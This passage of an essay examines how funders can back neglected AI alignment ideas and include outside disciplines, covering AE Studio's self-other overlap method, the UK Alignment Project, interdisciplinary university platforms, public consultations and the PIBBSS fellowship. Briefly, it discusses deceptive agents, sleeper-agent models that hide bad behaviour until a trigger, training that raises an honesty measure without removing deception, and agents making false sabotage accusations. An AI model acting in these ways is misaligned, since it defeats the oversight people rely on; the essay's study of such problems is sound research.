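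Another critic thought the method addressed the wrong problem, because people can't yet say precisely enough what they want an AI to do. That is a fair reason not to expect a full solution, but a method that only reduced deception would still be useful.

Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple stories and a small simulated environment, and that a model might deceive itself. They suggest testing the method on "sleeper agents", models that hide bad behaviour until a particular signal appears. A comparison with ordinary training on honest answers would also help, because instructing a model to be honest is a weak baseline.

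Still, the prototype turned a vague analogy with empathy into something critics could examine, and it took little computing time. Training all three models five times took about 65 minutes on one graphics processor, and generating the answers for the general test took about 43 hours. These figures leave out the researchers' time, but they suggest a funder can sometimes learn more from building a small version of a strange idea than from asking a panel to argue about it.

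One result can't show whether choosing neglected ideas is a good policy. A list of published papers leaves out the ideas that AE Studio tried and dropped, so nobody can use it to calculate the success rate. AE Studio (2026) announced that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had cited some of its later work, joint research with Anthropic on keeping dangerous knowledge in separate modules that a developer can remove before releasing a model. But Anthropic helped with this research and was able to judge and use it, so it is weak evidence of how ideas fare when no established organization is interested.

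### Unexamined and rejected ideas

The effective altruists' framework doesn't give enough support for reasoning from neglected problems to neglected ideas. A problem can be neglected because the people it harms have little power, but competent people can neglect an idea for solving a problem because they looked at it and decided it wouldn't work.

Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas are good. Reviewers reject 90 per cent of the bad ones, which is 81, and 30 per cent of the good ones, which is 3. About 4 per cent of the 84 rejected ideas are therefore good. Among ideas that nobody has examined, 10 per cent are good. Both sets are neglected, but an unexamined idea is nearly three times as likely to be good as a rejected one.

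The table also includes two other reasons for neglect. In the first, the reviewers don't know the subject well and reject 60 per cent of the good ideas and 90 per cent of the bad ones. In the second, the original reviewers approved an idea, but nobody has had the skills or money to try it.

| Why nobody is working on the idea | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approved it, but nobody could carry it out | 7 | 9 | 44% |
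| Nobody has examined it | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Reviewers who know the subject badly rejected it | 6 | 81 | 7% |
| Competent reviewers rejected it | 3 | 81 | 4% |

Knowing that an idea is neglected helps a funder only if the funder also knows which row it belongs to. AE Studio's practice of helping theorists who need engineers looks sensible by this standard, since some of those theorists' ideas may belong in the top row. Self-other overlap probably belonged in the second row. Carauleanu and colleagues found a few related methods from 2018 and 2019, such as one in which an agent predicts what others will do by imagining itself in their place, but describe the topic as relatively unexplored in machine learning. Critics have since examined it, so continued neglect would be a worse sign than the earlier neglect was.

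The distinction also affects how many good ideas a new review can find. If equally competent reviewers examine the 84 rejected ideas again, and make their mistakes independently of the first group, they will approve about two good ideas and eight bad ones. If they examined 84 new ideas instead, they would approve about six good ones and eight bad ones. Reviewers who share the first group's blind spots will reject the same three good ideas again. Reopening rejected ideas therefore makes most sense with reviewers from a different background, or when circumstances have changed, for instance if an experiment that was once impossible has become cheap.

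The example assumes that the unexamined ideas are as good on average as the original hundred. They may be worse if experts dismissed many of them at a glance and never wrote down why. A funder can check this fairly easily by asking a few experienced researchers whether they know of an objection. The proposer can try to answer a specific objection, but the funder learns very little about the idea if the researchers say only that nobody works on such things.

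### Agendas that do harm

A reader of AE Studio's 2023 plans objected that some agendas can do harm as well as waste time and money, and that anyone who ranks agendas by scale, solvability and neglect should also account for that risk. The reader thought that training AI on brain signals might lead it to manipulate those signals, and that brain–computer interfaces could lead to a dystopia if many people used them. The reader advised making many bets while limiting the damage any one of them could do.

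This weakens the case for having many agendas, because a second success adds little if the agendas are substitutes, while a second disaster may be as bad as the first. In the earlier example of spreading mentors more widely, going from four agendas to sixteen raised the chance of at least one sound agenda from 34 to 81 per cent. If each agenda also has a 2 per cent chance of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one does so rises from 8 to 28 per cent.

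Negative alignment taxes raise this problem too. It is easier to persuade developers to use a method that makes models both safer and more capable, but the gain in capability may bring dangerous systems closer. False reassurance is another risk. In the experiment with the blue and red agents, overlap averaged over more than 500 episodes distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones every time, and the researchers hoped this measure would be hard to fake. But a developer who trains a model to have high overlap can no longer rely on it as evidence of honesty, because training may increase overlap without removing the deception.

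Familiar agendas can also do harm, and the same reader mentioned worries about interpretability. But more people have had time to think about how a familiar agenda might go wrong. An unfamiliar agenda is more expensive to evaluate because the funder may have to pay someone to look for dangers before the work starts.

### An open call across disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sorts open questions by discipline, so that an economist or a complexity theorist can go straight to the part that concerns them. In its entry on the government's grants website, *The Alignment Project*, the institute welcomed people "just beginning to explore" the subject. AE Studio has to think of neglected ideas or hear about them. An open call can bring in ideas the funder has never heard of, but the funder then has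 to read them all.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60. New partners raised the total funding from £15 million to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per funded project.

The funded projects include a study by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris of how rules, incentives and memory could shape an AI system's behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make them easier to predict. Stanford's department of management science and engineering reports that Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned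 system.

Some of the money went to people already well known in the field. LawZero, founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, received a grant to develop a system designed to be safe because it has little agency of its own. Bengio is also one of the project's expert advisers, who the UK AI Security Institute says guide its direction and research focus. The institute's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest when assessing applications, and good insiders deserve funding too. But Bengio's dual role shows that an open call doesn't bring in only outsiders. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from the government department behind the institute, reports that the winners came from eight countries. Applicants came from 42, but without knowing how many applied from each, we can't tell whether the selection was biased.

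OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as wanting to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods failed to scale. OpenAI is making the insurance argument for diversity, even though it relies on those methods itself.

### Judging 800 proposals

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria:

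- The proposal must be relevant to the project's aims and show a clear understanding of the problem.
- It must be feasible within its budget and timetable.
- It must be innovative, going beyond incremental improvements.
- It must be actionable, with results that developers, policymakers or other researchers can use.
- The team must have the expertise, track record and resources to deliver it.

Applicants had to meet all five criteria. The innovation criterion favours unfamiliar ideas, but most of the others are easier to meet for people who already know the field. Small disadvantages can add up. If an established team has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, a newcomer has an 80 per cent chance, and the results are independent, the established team will meet all five 59 per cent of the time and the newcomer 33 per cent. The results are surely not independent, so the real gap may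 be smaller.

The institute first checked whether applicants were eligible. Its expert "Research Sponsors" then judged the quality of short first-stage proposals. Each shortlisted team worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on a full application. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed these applications, and a selection board made the decisions. Each member of the funding coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria, although OpenAI said its money would not influence the existing process.

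Reviewing on this scale takes a lot of expert time. The institute planned to send out the first-stage results one week after the deadline. It hasn't published its reviewing hours, so the hours here are invented. Suppose two people spent half an hour each on every short proposal, and sponsors spent eight hours on each of the 101 shortlisted teams. That makes about 1,600 hours before the final panel meets. At £100 an hour, it would cost £160,000, or 0.6 per cent of the fund. It is also nearly a full year of one expert's work, and would give 160 MATS trainees an hour a week of supervision for ten weeks. Evaluation can therefore be a heavy burden in a field with plenty of money and few experienced people.

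The UK AI Security Institute also gives no individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). This saves time but loses much of what the reviewers learned. If the 800 proposals had the same mix of good and bad ideas as the hundred in the example, and the reviewers made the same errors, they would have rejected 24 good ideas and 648 bad ones. The next funder to see one of these can't tell that it was reviewed, let alone why it was rejected. Even one sentence of feedback to each applicant would help, such as whether the reviewers doubted the idea, the plan or the team. With the applicants' permission, funders could share these reasons with one another.

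### Does help make proposals alike?

Sponsors could clarify a project's aims, comment on its methods and risks, adjust its budget and check that it met the Alignment Project's standards. An economist who has never worked on AI may have a good idea but describe the problem in a way that makes alignment researchers stop reading, and a few hours with a sponsor can fix that. Sponsorship also gives the panel proposals in a common form, which makes ideas from different disciplines easier to compare.

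However, applicants have good reason to accept a sponsor's suggestions, because they want a grant from the sponsor's institution and don't know which suggestions are optional. Sponsors had also screened the first-stage proposals, so applicants whose ideas appealed to none of them got no help. If the sponsors share an idea of what useful alignment research looks like, they could steer dozens of projects towards it without meaning to. Keeping sponsors off the final panel prevents them from arguing for projects they helped write, but their suggestions have already changed the proposals by then.

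Whether this matters depends on what changed. A clearer summary or a more realistic budget doesn't change the assumptions behind a project, but replacing an unfamiliar method with a standard one can remove the reason for funding it, even if the panel then gives it a higher score.

The institute could check whether the sponsor's help improves proposals or makes them more alike, because it has a version from before and after that help for each of the 101 teams. Outside experts could grade both versions without knowing which was which, and list the assumptions that would have to be true for each project to succeed. If the later versions are better and their assumptions are just as varied, the help works as intended. If many teams dropped unusual assumptions or adopted the same method, the process has made them more alike. The graders would need to allow for the later versions being longer and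 more detailed. In a future round, the institute could also give some teams a sponsor from their own discipline and see whether their proposals change less.

The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund for AI security, which opened in March 2025, also pairs shortlisted applicants with sponsors, typically for two weeks, according to the institute's *Grants*. If this pairing tends to make proposals alike, it could affect more than one programme.

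### First results and the second round

The institute has not yet reported any research results on its Alignment Project pages. It announced the grants in February 2026 and recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so many are probably still under way in December 2026. Grantees may also have published work that the institute has not listed. Each team has to submit a final report on its findings. Publishing all of these reports, including the disappointing ones, would let readers compare newcomers with established researchers.

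When the UK AI Security Institute and its department announced the grants, both said a second round would open in summer 2026. The institute later wrote on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason.

Several people from the institute's alignment team have left to start Resolution, a non-profit that hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he left for family reasons. He also wrote that safety teams at AI companies explore a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. Resolution will pursue a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, each under a director with considerable freedom. It does not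 currently plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentorship, and its founders acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for those researchers.

Uncertain funding is hardest on newcomers. An established alignment researcher who misses one grant can often apply to another funder who knows their work, but a mathematician who has spent a year on alignment may have no such contacts and may also have fallen behind in mathematics. Anyone who revised a rejected proposal or put off other work to apply in the summer of 2026 did so for a round that didn't open. If people in other disciplines hear about this, they will find the next invitation less convincing.

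The grant terms add to the difficulty. The institute normally pays each month's costs afterwards, once the team has reported on its milestones. A team with an average grant spread evenly over a year would have to find £37,500 a month in advance, which is much harder for two independent researchers than for a large university. Projects were supposed to start within two weeks of signing the agreement, and applicants pointed out at a webinar that this left no time to recruit anyone. Grants do not cover training, because the institute expects teams to have the necessary skills already. This is odd for a programme that welcomes beginners, though it does offer them an expert to consult during the project.

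Longer grants would waste less of what newcomers learn. Suppose each newcomer needs six months to understand the field before doing useful research. Funding 60 people for one year each then buys 360 months of useful research. Funding 30 people for two years each costs the same and buys 540 months, 50% more, but tests only half as many ideas. If a second round is certain, the funder can start with 60 one-year grants and renew the most promising. If it isn't, the funder has to choose between testing more ideas and giving each more time at the start, when it knows least about which newcomers will do well.

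## When rules require outsiders: university platforms and public consultations

The UK AI Security Institute invited people from other disciplines to apply for funding, but it did not require anyone to work with them. Some institutions will only grant funding or make a decision if people from outside the usual group are included. Such a rule can guarantee that outsiders are present without giving them any influence. Researchers have studied how this happens at universities in Europe and California, in a Dutch consultation on science and in US drug approval.

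### A university that made collaboration compulsory

In 2015 a small technical university in a Nordic country cancelled all its internal research funding for the next five years and told its staff to apply for the money again as members of "research platforms". Each platform had to include researchers from at least two of the university's three schools. Salmela, MacLeod and Munck af Rosenschöld (2021), in *Internally Incentivized Interdisciplinarity*, call the university "BizTech". Its managers wanted researchers to combine methods from different disciplines to solve sustainability problems, and also wanted to win more European grants.

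Staff proposed 12 platforms, and the university eventually funded six. Each received €350,000 to €400,000 a year, which it could spend on doctoral students, postdocs or a coordinator, but not on senior researchers' salaries. Salmela and colleagues followed three platforms that differed in structure and had started without outside funding. Between 2015 and 2019 they held 40 interviews with managers, professors and junior researchers. They looked for integration, in which disciplines learn from one another and produce an approach that none of them had before.

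Platform C, which studied the gap between measured and reported greenhouse gas emissions, came closest to token inclusion. Mathematicians and chemists chose the topic and framed the problems, and they could do their part without the others. The business researchers had to find a use for the emissions data. One told the interviewers that they still didn't understand how companies and countries arrived at their figures, and felt uncomfortable studying the uncertainties in them. The natural scientists expected investment calculations and market analyses, which this researcher considered undergraduate work.

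One of the engineering groups had also wanted most of the platform's money. The university intervened to make the groups share it evenly, so that the business researchers would not become "Santa's little helper", as one of them put it. But the business researchers still did not have an equal say in the research. The whole group never met, and Salmela and colleagues knew of nothing that its members had published together. The work was also a poor career move for the business researchers, because it could produce only empirical results and the leading journals in their field prefer theory.

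Platform B began in much the same way. Engineers were already developing realistic simulations of construction vehicles when business researchers joined them, at first to collect feedback from customers. This collaboration went well. The platform almost immediately won a national grant as large as its university funding, and at least three more projects followed. The partners met often, gave their doctoral students shared workspaces and published together. The business researchers also produced work useful to their own field, including new ideas about gamification, the use of game-like features outside games.

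Salmela and colleagues found something that might count as integration only in Platform B, and even there the effort was unequal. Two of the business researchers had strong engineering backgrounds and deliberately followed the engineering work, but the engineer who led the platform had little involvement in the business research.

Platform A was a loose network of 19 research groups. An equal split of its funding would have given each group about €20,000 a year, so the platform instead hired someone to bring groups together and help them apply for outside grants. Some professors were angry that they got no money for their own ideas, but the platform won a large EU project. One sustainability scientist complained that all the questions came from chemical engineering and left out matters such as product design. Salmela and colleagues thought one group was more likely to dominate the individual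 projects than to dominate the network.

Platforms B and C both had a strong technical group at their centre, so that alone can't explain why B succeeded and C didn't. In B, the business researchers helped the engineers talk to companies and to funders interested in business, which the engineers wanted. The lead engineer was also unusually open to collaboration, and the business researchers knew enough engineering to redirect their own work. With only two platforms to compare, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

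Salmela and colleagues argue that the rule made the usual difficulties of collaboration worse. Researchers normally look for partners worldwide, but those in BizTech had to find them on their own campus. Engineers had little reason to change their methods, because funders already favoured them, so the business researchers had to do most of the adapting. The university also kept promoting people for work in their own disciplines, so many staff treated the platforms as a way to recover their lost funding. The managers had never made clear whether they cared more about integration or grants, and a platform could win grants without achieving integration.

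### Working side by side

Many American universities have Organized Research Units, which sit outside the departments and support collaboration across disciplines. *Productivity and interdisciplinary impacts of Organized Research Units* (Hicks, 2021) examined publications by researchers in the units at the University of California, Davis, using text mining, in which a computer looks for patterns in the wording of many documents. The units had mostly produced multidisciplinary work, in which people from different disciplines interacted but did not integrate their approaches.

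According to Hicks's web page *Research*, this was one of several projects done "for hire" for a host office or research centre. That is a reason for some caution, though the result was hardly flattering to the units. A more important limit is that publications don't record who chose the question or who had to give way. The researchers at Davis may have been equal partners who preferred to divide up the work.

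Dividing up the work can be sensible, and Hicks does not think a multidisciplinary result is necessarily bad. When each partner takes a part they can solve with their own methods, nobody has to spend years learning another discipline. Reijula, Kuorikoski and MacLeod (2023) model this choice as a trade-off between fast, modular work and slower work on the problem as a whole. Solving the parts separately becomes riskier the more their solutions depend on each other. Reijula and colleagues doubt that short interdisciplinary projects are likely to find the best solutions to complex problems, and would prefer universities to support such collaborations for the long term.

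Suppose an economist designs rewards that encourage AI agents to report one another's sabotage, while engineers build the system that records the reports. The economist and the engineers have to agree on what counts as sabotage, though the economist doesn't need to learn how to train a model. But if the agents learn to make false accusations, the economist can no longer work separately from the engineers, because the rewards have to depend on what the recording system can verify.

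A second team can provide insurance against the failure of the first team's approach without any contact between them, but only if it pursues its own approach. Platform C's business researchers had instead become data analysts for someone else's project, so the platform made little use of the theories and methods that distinguished them from the natural scientists.

### How 11,700 questions became 140

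In 2015 the Netherlands invited anyone to submit questions for the country's scientists to answer. Members of the public and organisations sent in about 11,700. Juries of leading scientists sorted them into clusters and wrote a broader question for each cluster. Three conferences and more merging reduced the list to 140 questions, and research teams could then apply for money to work on them. Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public* puts the programme's budget at €130 million a year.

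The philosopher Hans Radder gives an example of what a question could lose when it was reworded. One question asked how to increase the inclusion, resilience and talents of young people with developmental problems. A jury member thought its core was "How can we have children grow up safely?" The new version no longer mentions developmental problems, inclusion or talent, and Radder points out that it could justify technocratic research on security.

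This is only one example, and merging many of the other questions probably did little harm. People sent in plenty of questions about the origins of the universe and of life, and a jury could combine dozens of these without losing much. Merging loses the most when a question is unusual, because the jury has to stretch it to fit a cluster of more common ones. But unusual questions matter most in a consultation meant to find concerns that scientists have overlooked.

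Radder also objects to who ran the process. The coalition in charge included employers' associations and established policy organisations, but it did not hear from labour unions, campaign groups or grassroots organisations of academics.

Molenaar's *A Plurality of Voices* gives a much more favourable account. Some academics had feared that "the man in the street" would steer their research, and nearly every organisation involved had worried at some point about losing money. Molenaar considers the scientists' juries a key to the agenda's success, because scientists who helped write the final questions came to feel that the agenda was partly theirs. He adds that the many public meetings increased interest in science and support for it.

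There is also a good case for letting experts rewrite questions, because people outside a field may not know which questions have already been answered, or how to turn a worry into something a team can investigate. *The Art of Asking Questions, and why Scientists Are Better at it* (2017), another chapter in the book on the agenda that Molenaar co-edited, has a title that expresses this view bluntly.

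Radder and Molenaar are largely describing the same step. The juries won the scientists' support by giving them control over the wording, which left the public with less. This was reasonable if the main aim was to build support for research, but a serious loss if the aim was to let other people's concerns change what scientists study. The juries could have reduced that loss by asking some of the people behind each rewritten question whether it still meant the same thing. With 11,700 submissions this would have taken time, but much less than five years of research on the wrong question.

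### Patients with a link to the company

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds meetings with patients to learn how they weigh the benefits and risks of possible treatments. In October 2014 it held one about low sexual desire in women. At the time, a company was seeking approval for flibanserin, a drug for this condition, after two failed attempts. In trials the drug had led to an average of one more enjoyable sexual experience every two months. The FDA approved it in August 2015.

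Holman and Geislar (2018), in *Sex Drugs and Corporate Ventriloquism*, used the meeting documents to separate patients who had links to the company from those who didn't. The company had often paid for the first group's travel to the meeting. The two groups understood their condition in distinctly different ways. The company may have changed its patients' views or found patients who already held convenient ones. Either way, the organisers didn't notice the division, and company-linked patients could appear to speak for patients in general.

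Segal, who attended the meeting as an observer, describes the drug in *Sex, drugs, and rhetoric* (2018) as "not convincingly either safe or effective". The industry also sponsored Even the Score, a campaign that presented approval as a matter of equality between women and men. According to The Hastings Center's *The Score is Even*, the campaign had promised to keep going until there was true equality in sexual health, but its last website post was a victory video the day after the approval.

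The organisers could not learn what patients in general thought from a group that the company had helped to assemble, and counting the patients in the room would not have revealed the problem. This does not prove that the patients' testimony decided the outcome, or that those with links to the company were insincere. Some of them may have had excellent reasons for wanting the drug.

A powerful organisation can therefore influence outsiders by choosing which ones to support. Holman and Justin Bruner have described the same effect in research, where a company can shift a field's results by funding scientists whose work already tends to favour it, without asking any of them to change what they write. An AI company could get friendly outside critics in the same way.

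Holman and Geislar recommend that regulators keep checking how reliable such meetings are and design them to withstand the tricks that companies are likely to try. They think it would be better still to align the parties' interests, so that regulators don't have to keep responding to new tricks. These remedies suit cases where one party has an obvious motive to interfere and somebody else runs the meeting. They would have been less useful in the Netherlands, where no single company was trying to take over the agenda and the people who ran the process also narrowed it.

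### Who can change the question, and who can leave

Outsiders took part in all these cases, but other people held most of the power. The last column of the table is partly inferred from how each arrangement worked.

| Case | Who decided the question | Who controlled the money | What outsiders could achieve by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| BizTech, Platform C | Mathematicians and chemists | The platform, until the university insisted on equal shares | Little, since the others could do their research without them |
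| Dutch research agenda | Juries of scientists | The programme's funders | Nothing, since the juries already had their questions |
| FDA meeting on sexual desire | The FDA | The company paid for many patients' travel | Little, since the patients linked to the company would have stayed |

Control of the research question matters most at the start, because the question determines whose skills are useful. Once the natural scientists in Platform C had defined their problem as measuring emissions, the business researchers' theories were irrelevant. The university corrected the distribution of money, but by then the business researchers could only spend their fair share on more work on a question that didn't suit them. If they had helped choose the topic, the group might have studied why companies report their emissions inaccurately, which is as much about business as chemistry.

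Money can affect who takes part as well as what they do. In the FDA case, travel money helped determine which patients attended. At BizTech, people had no other source of internal funding, so they joined platforms they might otherwise have avoided.

People who can leave have bargaining power only if the others need them. BizTech's rule gave outsiders some of this power when the platforms applied, since no school could apply alone, but that power lasted only until the grant arrived. After that, Platform C's natural scientists had little need for their partners, while a business researcher who left would have given up the only internal funding on offer. Platform B's engineers still needed the business researchers to deal with companies, so they had a reason to keep them satisfied.

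A funder could give outsiders more lasting power by paying them directly and letting them take their grants to another team. It could also involve them in writing the research question before anyone applies. But teams may hesitate to plan around a partner who can leave halfway through a project, and outsiders would have to learn a good deal about the field before they could help choose a useful question. These problems are especially difficult for programmes that bring scientists from other fields into alignment, because the newcomers depend on insiders for training as well as money.

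Insiders can leave too. In 2006 a Belgian programme began bringing researchers, civil-society groups and citizens together to discuss the future of nanotechnology. The organisers expected conflict but wanted participants to find common ground by listening to one another and questioning their own assumptions. Several nanotechnologists rejected the idea of asking non-experts to assess science and proposed educating the public instead. The philosopher Jeroen Van Bouwel and his co-author Michiel Van Oudheusden argue that the programme could not cope with people who disagreed about its rules, because it relied on everybody wanting a consensus.

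In France, activists came to think that official forums on new technologies existed to contain criticism rather than share power. They stopped cooperating, and in 2013 a group of them dressed as chimpanzees and invaded a public forum on synthetic biology in Paris. When critics like these leave, the people who remain may find it much easier to agree. An organiser who reports their agreement as the public's opinion has been misled, because the consultation failed to keep its critics.

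Van Bouwel and Van Oudheusden would therefore allow participants to keep disagreeing, even about the rules. This process may not reach a decision in time, and officials may have to overrule someone. They would at least do so openly, instead of claiming a consensus they had reached only because their opponents had left. However, no set of rules will attract people who don't trust the organisers.

Some outsiders have had more influence by organising themselves. Indigenous and disability activists changed research in several fields through their own movements, without depending on an institution's invitation. But funders can't create such movements on demand, and some movements turn against science altogether.

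### Assigned and genuine disagreement

An institution could try to avoid this trouble by asking one of its own members to argue the opposing side. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared "devil's advocates", who had been told to disagree, with people who really did disagree. The genuine dissenters stimulated more original thinking in the people who heard them.

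This may be because people treat a devil's advocate's objections as part of a game. They can give a quick answer and move on, knowing that nobody in the room believes the objection. A genuine dissenter will keep asking until the answer is good enough, and may know things about the opposing position that someone playing a role would never think of. We can't tell from a short experiment how large this difference would be over several years of research, and an assigned critic is probably still better than none. But the result is evidence against assuming that any capable insider can fill the role of outsider.

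It also suggests another way inclusion can become token. If outsiders learn that they are invited back only when their objections are mild, they may start to act like devil's advocates, raising the expected points and dropping them when someone replies. An organisation would then bear most of the burden of including them but lose the persistence that made their disagreement useful.

### How often does inclusion fail?

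The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who was on the research team that studied BizTech, reviewed these cases in 2022. She concluded that rules imposed from above are imprecise tools for increasing diversity, and that philosophers should be wary of recommending them. Such rules nearly always serve several aims. When the people who apply or follow a rule care more about grants or avoiding criticism, they tend to find a way to satisfy it without achieving the intended diversity.

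Researchers are especially good at satisfying such rules without changing their work. Studies of targeted funding have found that they can describe the work they already wanted to do in whatever terms the funder prefers. A rule that every alignment team must include a social scientist would probably produce many proposals that name one, but it would be much harder to tell from the proposals how many of these people had changed the plan.

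Rules work better when an institution can measure what it wants. Koskinen accepts that hiring quotas may well raise the share of women in a university's science departments, because anyone can count the people hired. Influence on a research question is much harder to measure. Funders may therefore be tempted to treat attendance as a sign of influence, although attendance did not guarantee influence for the business researchers in Platform C or the patients at the FDA meeting.

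Koskinen cautions that her cases show these failures can happen, but not how common they are or how well a better-designed rule would work. She was looking for the limits of such measures and chose cases that revealed them, so we can't use the cases to estimate a failure rate. BizTech illustrates the problem on a smaller scale, since the study covered only three of its six platforms.

The cases also lack a proper comparison. Strong groups dominate weaker ones in voluntary collaborations too, and nobody knows what BizTech's researchers would have done if the university had left their funding alone. Platform B's engineers and business researchers might have worked together anyway. Judging the rule by either Platform B or Platform C alone would be misleading.

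Some benefits may also appear later. Koskinen allows that even researchers in a subordinate role see more of other disciplines than they would within their own, and that this could influence their future work. Salmela and colleagues held their last interviews in 2019, a year before the platforms were due to end, so they could not have observed such an effect.

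## Bringing other sciences into alignment: the PIBBSS fellowship

Unlike BizTech, which forced its researchers to work with other disciplines, the PIBBSS fellowship is voluntary, so it shows how outsiders fare when both sides want to collaborate. Since 2022, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has matched researchers from biology, neuroscience, physics, philosophy and the social sciences with alignment researchers for about three months at a time. Each fellow receives a stipend and works on a project that connects their subject with AI safety.

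The organisers reasoned that brains, ant colonies and economies, like AI, behave in intelligent or complex ways, and that other disciplines already know a good deal about them. An evolutionary biologist might recognise a problem that machine-learning researchers haven't met yet, or know why an obvious solution fails. PIBBSS warns its fellows to watch for differences between natural systems and AI. It is also sceptical of being "interdisciplinary for the sake of it", and wants a specific reason to expect each project to help.

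### Twenty fellows in 2022

PIBBSS received 121 applications for its first fellowship, gave about 60 applicants a work task, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. When they started, six knew almost nothing about AI risk, ten had heard of it but hadn't followed the technical discussions, and only four had followed them.

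The fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk and then 12 weeks on their projects, with 14 mentors. In its retrospective on the cohort, PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research programmes. Its examples include work on how brains shape their own rewards and on how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. PIBBSS thought at least 11 to 15 fellows had gained significant exposure to alignment, and that 12 would have had much less contact with it without the programme. The programme also led to three to five long-term collaborations.

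Of the ten mentors who filled in a survey, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, including six who said it was better. They mentioned new perspectives on their own research, future collaborators, and results from the projects themselves.

The organisers were judging their own programme while applying for money to run it again. They did not define "interesting progress" or ask outside researchers to grade the projects, and their range of 6 to 10 is 30 to 50 per cent of the cohort. The mentors were more independent, but they had volunteered and so probably liked the idea already. They were also rating the use of their own time, and a mentor can enjoy talking with a neuroscientist all summer without the field learning much. Still, the dilution objection is about mentors' time, and the eight favourable mentors are more than half of all 14, whatever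 the others thought.

### What the organisers thought went wrong

The fellows finished little that outsiders could read. One reader asked why the retrospective didn't link to the projects that excited its writers, and the organisers replied that many fellows had not yet published. Some were still working, some had submitted papers to academic venues, some worried about spreading dangerous information, and some had mainly helped a mentor think. These are good reasons, but without published work, outsiders couldn't check the organisers' verdict. Three months can also be too soon to judge a project. One from 2022, on how a learning system could adapt its own motivation over a lifetime, became a conference paper in 2024.

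Academic careers left some fellows with less time for their PIBBSS projects. These fellows also tended to aim for something like a journal paper, when a forum post would have reached alignment researchers sooner. PIBBSS counted this as a shortcoming and planned to be more careful about accepting people with competing commitments. But a paper in a fellow's own field can persuade colleagues who never read alignment forums, and it gives the fellow a career reason to continue working on alignment. A programme that selects against academic ties may end up with fellows who are easier to work with but bring less knowledge from other fields.

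The organisers also had trouble connecting other sciences to work on machine-learning systems. About 11 fellows worked on the theory of agents, on complex systems, or on minds and brain-inspired AI, and roughly half of this work gained momentum. These topics use much the same concepts as the fellows' own disciplines. About five others worked on the foundations of aligning systems built with current methods. Looking back, mentors were less excited about these projects than about the rest, and the results varied more. The fellows who succeeded mostly knew some machine learning already.

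Results from evolutionary biology, for example, are hard to apply to training neural networks. Both evolution and training favour whatever scores well, but a biologist has to know what in a neural network corresponds to a gene, an organism or an environment. PIBBSS found that nobody understood such correspondences well enough, and that its own teaching of machine learning hadn't made up for this. The outsiders therefore did best on topics that the organisers themselves say have mostly indirect benefits for safety, while the fellows who did well on more directly useful topics were the least like outsiders.

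### The missing social scientists

The 2022 call for applications asked for sociologists, political economists and legal theorists as well as natural scientists. Only three of the 20 fellows were social scientists, and none came from law, sociology or political theory. The shortage was already visible in the applications, so selection alone can't explain it. PIBBSS thought it had done reasonably well with computational social scientists but badly with those who work mainly with concepts and theories.

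Little changed the next year. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić report in *Retrospective* that most fellows in 2023 studied natural or biological systems. Ammann and Nešić still believed there were lessons to learn from social systems, but PIBBSS had become better known among neuroscientists, philosophers and people who study evolution and dynamical systems. This imbalance could easily continue by itself, since former fellows recommend the programme to colleagues and help choose new fellows. Mentors may matter too, because a neuroscientist can find many alignment researchers who want to look inside a neural network, while a political theorist may struggle to find one who needs a theory of institutions.

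The main exception was Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law who joined in 2023. He worked out how courts could make AI developers pay for the risks they create, through liability that doesn't depend on proving negligence and through punitive damages for risks too large to insure. His paper received press coverage, and he later joined the PIBBSS board. The project used his legal expertise without first having to translate it into machine learning. Because it concerned companies' incentives rather than the technical problem of aligning a model, it is better evidence that lawyers can help with AI governance than that they can supply new alignment methods.

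### From Prague to Cape Town

PIBBSS changed its second fellowship, which had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, to address some of the earlier failures. Fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than the first cohort, and most were finishing doctorates or working as postdocs. They reported on their goals and progress at the start, middle and end, worked together in Prague for six weeks, and presented their results at a symposium that drew about 170 people. A handful worked without a mentor. Ammann and Nešić thought both the research and the fellows' commitment to AI risk had improved since 2022, though they too were assessing a programme they ran.

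In 2024 the fellowship moved to a shared AI safety office in London. PIBBSS lists 12 projects from that year and says the fellows were again more senior, produced more work that was ready to publish, and engaged more with current AI systems. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine said they would probably mentor again. One mentor called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). That is a respectable result for a newcomer, but the mentor was judging the work by the standards of an established agenda. The organisers wanted a better balance of research directions in future and more technical support for experiments.

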